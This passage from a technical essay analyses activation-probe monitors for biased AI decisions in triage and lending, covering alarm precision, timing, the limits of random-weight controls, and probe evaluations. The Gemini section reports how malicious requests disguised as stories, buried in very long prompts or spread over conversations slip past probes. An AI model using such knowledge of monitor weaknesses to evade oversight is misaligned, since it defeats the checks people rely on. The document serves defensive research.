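The triage model made a different mistake. It settled on a diagnosis too early, which doctors call premature closure, and then kept it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five models on medical multiple-choice questions after removing the correct option. The models still chose an answer 55% to 81% of the time on one set of questions and 53% to 82% on another. The models also gave inappropriate answers to 78% of 191 questions that physicians had written to mislead them. Instructions that stressed safety reduced these rates but did not eliminate the problem.

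This makes an unjustified first guess likely, but a model might still drop the guess when new facts arrive. *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark, simulates consultations with patients who have two conditions at once. When the two were equally severe, GPT-5.6 identified the condition whose signs came up first about twice as often as the other. Its most common final answer included the first condition but not the second, although it had been instructed not to stop at one diagnosis. As in the triage conversations that Srirag and colleagues studied, the model could be anchoring on the patient's opening words, which requires no self-reinforcing loop.

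A patient's beliefs can also anchor a model's diagnosis. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, six older models diagnosed simulated patients less accurately when the patients had biased beliefs about their own illness. Accuracy hardly changed in consultations with unbiased patients, so conversation alone did not cause the drop.

The best evidence about a loop comes from *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, which split medical cases into parts and revealed them over several turns. In one version, the model saw the question from the start, could answer whenever it thought it had enough information, and could change its answer later. In the other, it saw the question only at the end and answered once. Comparing the final answers comes close to the test for self-reinforcement, because both versions contain the same medical facts but only the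 first lets the model commit to an answer early.

The table covers 600 cases and the six models that gave a final answer in more than 98% of them. It omits the other five because their missing answers would make the comparison misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, gave no final answer in 22% of cases when it saw the question first.

| Model | All facts at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last |
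|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| o4-mini | 95.3% | 76.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |
| Med42-v2-8B | 72.5% | 38.7% | 48.9% | 62.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 46.5% | 31.1% | 29.4% | 39.0% |

All six models did worse when they answered early. GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and GPT-OSS-20B recovered almost completely once they had the remaining facts. The other three ended 10 to 14 points below the accuracy they reached when they answered only once, as one would expect if a wrong early answer kept influencing later ones.

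The three models that recovered are reasoning models, while the other three have no trained reasoning mode. This matches the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, in which only models with a thinking mode were unaffected by their own earlier mistakes. The Med42 models had extra medical training, but it did not protect them.

The comparison is imperfect because the models in the first version also received the question and answer options earlier. This alone may have made some of them process the facts less thoroughly. To test this, researchers could show the question first but delete the model's early answers before each new turn. They could also count how often the final answer repeats the first wrong one, since a model could be wrong both times for different reasons.

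External feedback can also make a wrong diagnosis persist. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* includes an excerpt in which a model considers why its previous attempt was only partly correct and reasons that its working diagnosis might be right, while the error might lie in the alternatives or the treatment plan. A hospital that gave its model similarly vague feedback could reinforce the diagnosis it wanted the model to reconsider.

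### European law and monitoring at a bank

The European Union's AI Act classifies as high-risk many systems that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or triage emergency patients. The provider, usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must meet most of the requirements for the system itself. A hospital or bank that uses the system has separate duties, such as human oversight. The high-risk rules will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

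Article 10 covers training and testing data and, as Tripathy and Buckmann point out, calls for measures to detect, prevent and mitigate possible biases. Under the text adopted in 2024, providers are to pay particular attention to cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs.

Article 15's provision on "feedback loops" covers systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Their providers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will affect later inputs. A triage model with fixed weights does not learn in this way, even if its earlier guess becomes part of its input, so a loop within one conversation probably falls outside this provision. The provider would still have to meet the article's general requirements for accuracy and resilience to errors.

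Neither article requires anyone to inspect activations. A provider could try to meet these duties by testing only the system's decisions, but the hiring study suggests that such tests would need to include the details the system will receive in practice.

At least one large bank, Barclays, is working on monitoring AI by studying its inner workings. Two of its quantitative analysts discuss their method in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), a podcast from the trade publication Risk.net. Such a method could be useful in research long before a bank trusts it with live lending decisions. Before using it there, the bank would need to know how often the monitor's warnings coincide with decisions that change when only the applicant's name changes.

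## How much a monitor could catch

The share of a monitor's alarms that are right depends on how common the bias is and how well the monitor detects it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a triage model makes 10,000 decisions, and in 100 of them the patient's remark about a dreadful week at work changes the triage level. A probe flags 80% of these biased decisions and 5% of the other 9,900. That gives 80 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 14% of the alarms are right. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, there would be 99 false alarms, and about 45% of all alarms would be right.

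In general, if a share $\pi$ of decisions is biased, and the probe flags a share $r$ of the biased decisions and a share $f$ of the unbiased ones, the share of its alarms that are right is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The table keeps $r$ at 80% and varies the other two.

| Biased decisions in 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms at 5% | Alarms that are right | False alarms at 1% | Alarms that are right |
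|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | about 500 | 2% | about 100 | 7% |
| 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% | 99 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 64% | 90 | 90% |

Arcuschin and colleagues discovered loan biases that shifted approval rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points, so a realistic rate may be a few biased decisions in every hundred. Laboratory tests usually have a much higher rate. The *CogBias* probes averaged 97.8% accuracy, but half of their test prompts were of the kind they had to detect. If a probe were that accurate on both biased and unbiased decisions, and only 1% of decisions were biased, fewer than a third of its alarms would be correct.

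Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would also reduce the share of biased decisions the monitor catches, because it requires raising the probe's threshold. If that share dropped from 80% to 50%, only about a third of the alarms would be right.

### From alarms to prevented decisions

An alarm helps only if it comes early enough and the correction works. Suppose 60% of the true alarms come in time, and the correction succeeds in half of those cases. The monitor then prevents

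$$100 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 24$$

of the 100 biased decisions. A perfect probe with the same timing and the same correction would prevent only 30. If every true alarm came in time, the original probe would prevent 40, so in this example better timing is worth more than better detection.

Each share has to be measured on the cases that passed the previous stage. The biases that a probe detects earliest might be the strongest, and the strongest might be the hardest to correct. In that case, a success rate of 50% measured on all biased decisions would be too high for the 48 that the monitor caught in time.

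The correction also acts on the false alarms. If it spoiled 5% of the 495 wrongly flagged decisions, it would create about 25 bad decisions, canceling out the 24 it prevented. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would create about 5. Sending each alarm to a clinician might avoid this harm, but at a 5% false-alarm rate the clinician would review 575 cases to prevent 24 biased decisions.

Some of these quantities have been easier to measure for other targets, such as invented facts, requests for help with cyberattacks, and repetitive text. The results give an idea of what probes can do, but none concerns bias.

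### Invented facts in long answers

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to flag names, dates and citations that a model had made up. The researchers had models write long, detailed answers, and Claude 4 Sonnet used web searches to check the names, dates and citations in them. A linear probe learned from these labels to score every token as the model wrote it. In a stronger version, the researchers also trained small additions to the model's weights, which made invented items easier to detect but could change what the model wrote.

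The table shows the share of invented items that the probes caught in Llama-3.3-70B at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The last column gives the best of three measures of the model's uncertainty. For mathematics, the probes had to flag wrong answers.

| Test | Linear probe | Probe with added weights | Best uncertainty measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 65% | 72% | 39% |
| Long medical answers, not used in training | 65% | 71% | 26% |
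| Short trivia answers | 86% | 95% | 55% |
| Mathematics, not used in training | 69% | 65% | 43% |

The probes worked well on unfamiliar subjects but less well on long answers. Probes trained only on short answers had an AUC on long answers about 0.10 below that of probes trained on long ones, regardless of how many short examples were used. When probes trained on long answers were tested on short ones, the gap was less than 0.05.

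The 10% false-alarm rate applies to each item, not to each answer. An answer with 30 correct names and dates would contain three false alarms on average. If false alarms were independent, 96% of such answers would contain at least one. A triage monitor that checks every token would have the same problem, so its false-alarm rate should be the share of unbiased decisions with an alarm anywhere in the text.

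Obeso and colleagues also used the alarms to stop a model and have it reply that it didn't know. Without this intervention, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of a set of difficult factual questions and got fewer than 30% of its attempts right. Stopping the model when the monitor's score was high made the remaining answers more reliable, but reducing invented facts meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers.

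Probes trained on one model worked almost as well on text written by another, with AUCs typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower. This makes them easier to reuse, but it also suggests that they mostly compare the text with information stored in the model reading it. They don't need access to the state that produced the mistake. A second model couldn't detect a bias that never shows in the text.

### Misuse probes in Gemini

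Google has put probes into its Gemini service to detect users who want help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the tests behind these probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained the probes on short prompts and conversations with several turns, then tested them on other material, including prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares a simple probe, the probe they chose for further experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the text.

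| Input | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks caught** | | | |
| Short prompts | 86% | 91% | 91% |
| Very long prompts | 1% | 97% | 94% |
| Conversations that turn malicious | 37% | 74% | 86% |
| Requests disguised as stories | 52% | 58% | 79% |
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
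| Harmless cybersecurity questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The simple probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a short malicious request in a long prompt barely changes the average. If 100 tokens score 5 each and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is about −1. The selected probe calculates a weighted average for every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest.

Using the highest score risks false alarms instead, because a longer text gives harmless passages more chances to score high. One probe that used the peak of a running average flagged 13.6% of the ordinary long prompts. Another, which added up the highest scores from 20 detectors, flagged 82%. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but took 22 times the resources.

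The last row of the table, which covers harmless cybersecurity questions, may be the most relevant to a bias monitor. These questions include requests to explain a famous data breach, which look much like attacks. Triage has similar cases, such as a woman who mentions stress and really is having a panic attack. If 1% of decisions were biased and the monitor performed like the selected probe, about 57% of its alarms would be correct at the false-alarm rate for ordinary short prompts, but only 12% would be correct at the rate for harmless cybersecurity questions.

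A second check can remove many false alarms. Kramár and colleagues used a probe for clear cases and sent uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of the prompts to Gemini gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide. In triage, the hospital could rerun each flagged case without the patient's remark about work, which would mean rerunning 575 cases instead of 10,000.

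These probes monitored only what users wrote. Kramár and colleagues did not test whether a probe could detect a problem partway through the model's own answer, which is where a self-reinforcing bias would develop.

### Alarms before the failure begins

In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) measured how often an alarm for repetition loops comes in time. In these loops, a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. The model's own text probably sustains the loop, as it would a self-reinforcing bias, but a loop is a fault in the form of the output and doesn't show whether the model treats people unfairly.

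They trained linear probes to fire from 256 tokens before the first repeated passage. They set each threshold so that at most 5% of healthy answers in a validation set triggered any alarm, and kept it fixed for the test. In the test, the probes in the table raised false alarms on between 5.2% and 5.6% of healthy answers. The columns for early alarms count only loops that triggered an alarm at all.

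| Model | Loops flagged | First alarm before the loop: probe | Best text-only rule | Random alarms | Median first alarm of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 100% | 66% | 30% | 25% | 172 tokens before the loop |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 59% | 36% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 26% | 20% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The probes flagged nearly every loop in all three models, but in Mistral most of the alarms came too late. The text-only rules checked for repetition already in the text, and they gave warning hardly more often than alarms triggered at random moments would.

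The probes also gave less warning on prompts from two sources that were not in their training data. They still flagged almost all loops in Llama and Mistral, but only 20% of the first alarms in Llama and 12% in Mistral came before the loop. If the share caught in time fell from 60% to 20% in the triage calculation, the monitor would prevent 8 biased decisions instead of 24.

An AUC would have hidden these differences. One rule flagged the last token of any answer that reached the length limit. Its AUC was at least 0.998 in every model, because all loops run to that limit, but it could never give a warning. In Apertus and Llama, loops typically began after a healthy answer would have ended, so the probes may also have gained some accuracy by detecting that the answer was long.

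Even here, the probe would have raised roughly 200 false alarms and 116 true ones, given its measured rates and the roughly 3% of Apertus's test answers that contained a loop. De Negri and colleagues have not yet used the alarms to stop or steer a model, so their results cover detection and timing but not repair.

### Convincing results from random networks

A probe can perform well in a test without detecting what it is labeled as detecting. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many areas of its brain without correcting for chance matches, and found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

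*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. Researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, a small language model from 2018. They repeated this with 100 copies of BERT whose weights they replaced with random numbers. The probes on the trained model did much better than guessing at every layer, but their accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of the probes on the random copies at any layer.

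A random network has learned nothing about films, but different words still produce different activations, so a probe can learn that reviews containing "awful" tend to be negative. Similarly, a triage probe could detect the patient's remark about work in a network that has never learned to diagnose.

The test works by counting how many random copies do at least as well as the trained model. If $T$ is the probe's accuracy on the trained model, and $T_b$ is its accuracy on copy $b$ of $B$ copies, the p-value is

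$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}$$

If 3 of 100 random copies matched the trained triage model, $\hat p$ would be 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the lowest possible $\hat p$ is about 0.048, so 20 are just enough to meet the usual threshold of 0.05.

Some findings hold up under this comparison. Probes for parts of speech did better on the middle layers of the trained BERT than on the random copies, though the margin was much smaller than the one over simple guessing. Probes for the locations of places also did better on the final layers of another model, Pythia-160m, than on random copies of it. Much of the location information was already present before the first layer, in the numbers that represent each word.

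A probe that fails the comparison could still raise useful alarms, but it would provide no evidence of a biased state, and a program that reads the text might do the same job. Even a probe that passes may detect something that has no effect on the decision. In the mortgage experiment, for example, a monitor that reacted to the racial difference in Gemma's activations would have flagged many decisions that race had not changed.

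### Cues that accompany the target

Probes can also learn words and phrasing that happen to occur with the target in their training data. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined probes for malicious prompts that were at least 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets they were trained on. The probes' accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar datasets. A probe for Llama-3.1-70B that was 99.6% accurate on familiar datasets detected only 13% of the malicious prompts in one unfamiliar dataset and 17% in another.

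A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original datasets, with above 95% accuracy in most tests. Wang and colleagues then made the malicious prompts harmless without changing their structure, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread" in a request for instructions. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these prompts as malicious. When the researchers rephrased the same harmless requests, the error rate fell to between 0% and 17%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of innocent questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

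Better training data can reduce this problem. Wang and colleagues took their harmless examples from general collections, so training did little to teach the probes to distinguish a dangerous request from a similar harmless one. Kramár and colleagues included harmless cybersecurity questions in training, and their selected probe flagged only 6.7% of new ones. A triage probe would likewise need many training examples in which a patient mentions stress and the model still chooses the right level.

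### No answer key for bias

A reader cannot tell from a single triage level whether the model was biased, whereas they can look up an invented date or see a repetition loop on the page. Even a rerun without the remark about work may not reveal the bias, because a model's answers can vary from run to run. Suppose the model chooses level 4 in 70 of 100 runs with the remark and 50 of 100 without it. If the remark only ever pushes towards level 4, it accounts for about 20 of the 70 answers, but nothing shows which 20. Researchers could estimate how strongly the remark affects each case, then check whether the probe's scores rise with that effect.

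Wrong labels are especially damaging when the target is rare. Obeso and colleagues tested their labelling method on passages where they had planted errors. The method found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. With the same error rates on the 10,000 triage decisions, it would label 81 of the 100 biased decisions as biased, along with 1,564 unbiased ones. Scored against those labels, a perfect probe would appear to catch only 5% of the biased decisions. Invented facts are more common than biased decisions are here, so wrong labels do less damage in the original study, but a bias monitor would need much more accurate labels.

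### Single answers and long conversations

The meaning of a direction in a model's activations may change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions about basic science and about the model itself. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the true one, then added up the differences. The total is positive when the probe scores true answers higher on average, and negative when it scores false answers higher.

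At first the probe failed when a prompt told the model to give wrong answers because it was "opposite day". The researchers added such prompts to the probe's training data so that it would track whether an answer was true rather than whether the model was supposed to give it. They then replayed one conversation in which a model comes to claim that it is conscious and another in which it comes to describe itself as a god. The scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but the total for questions about the conversation's topic became negative, which means the probe rated false answers as more factual than true ones.

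The same thing happened when Gemma wrote its own side of the conversation about consciousness. A story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adapts its representations to the role the conversation gives it.

These conversations were chosen to be dramatic, and a triage conversation may not reverse a probe's readings. But the result shows that checking a monitor with general questions during a conversation isn't enough, because the probe may still read those correctly after it has failed on the subject under discussion. The researchers also found that steering along one direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation, so a correction tested on single answers might do something else by the tenth turn.

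### Controls for a credible test

A test of a triage probe would need at least four controls.

| Control | How to apply it | Result that would count against the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Models with random weights | Run the same notes through random copies, keep the labels from the real model, and train a new probe on each copy | The probes on the random copies do about as well |
| Matched prompts | Compare similar notes that all mention stress, where the remark changes the level in only some cases | The probe flags both kinds equally often |
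| Held-out domains | Train and set the threshold on chest pain, then test on other complaints and another hospital's notes | It catches far fewer biased decisions or raises far more false alarms |
| Text-only monitor | Give a word-count classifier and a language model the same text at the same moment, with the same false-alarm limit | They catch as many biased decisions just as early |

The text-only monitor matters most for deciding whether to use a probe at all. In the Gemini tests, a language model that read the prompts had a slightly lower overall error rate than the selected probe, but cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. So a probe can be worth using because it is cheap, even if it detects nothing that the text doesn't show. The probe should have a clearer advantage when the written reasoning omits the bias, and matched prompts would show whether it does.

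The test should also include whole conversations, with the threshold fixed in advance and the model's earlier answers left in. If the probe detects a self-reinforcing bias, its score should be highest where removing the early guess changes the final level.

The number of biased cases limits how precisely the share a probe catches can be estimated. If the probe catches 8 out of 10, the true share could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. If it catches 80 out of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. When only 1% of decisions are biased, finding 100 biased ones takes about 10,000 decisions, each run at least twice.

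Finally, researchers could directly measure how many biased decisions a monitor prevents, instead of multiplying three separate estimates. They would run the same cases without a monitor, with the probe triggering the correction, and with the correction triggered equally often at random. In the *VERS* experiment, random timing worked as well as the probe's timing. If the probe's alarms prevented 24 biased decisions in triage and random alarms prevented 20, most of the benefit would come from the correction itself, and the probe would have added only 4.
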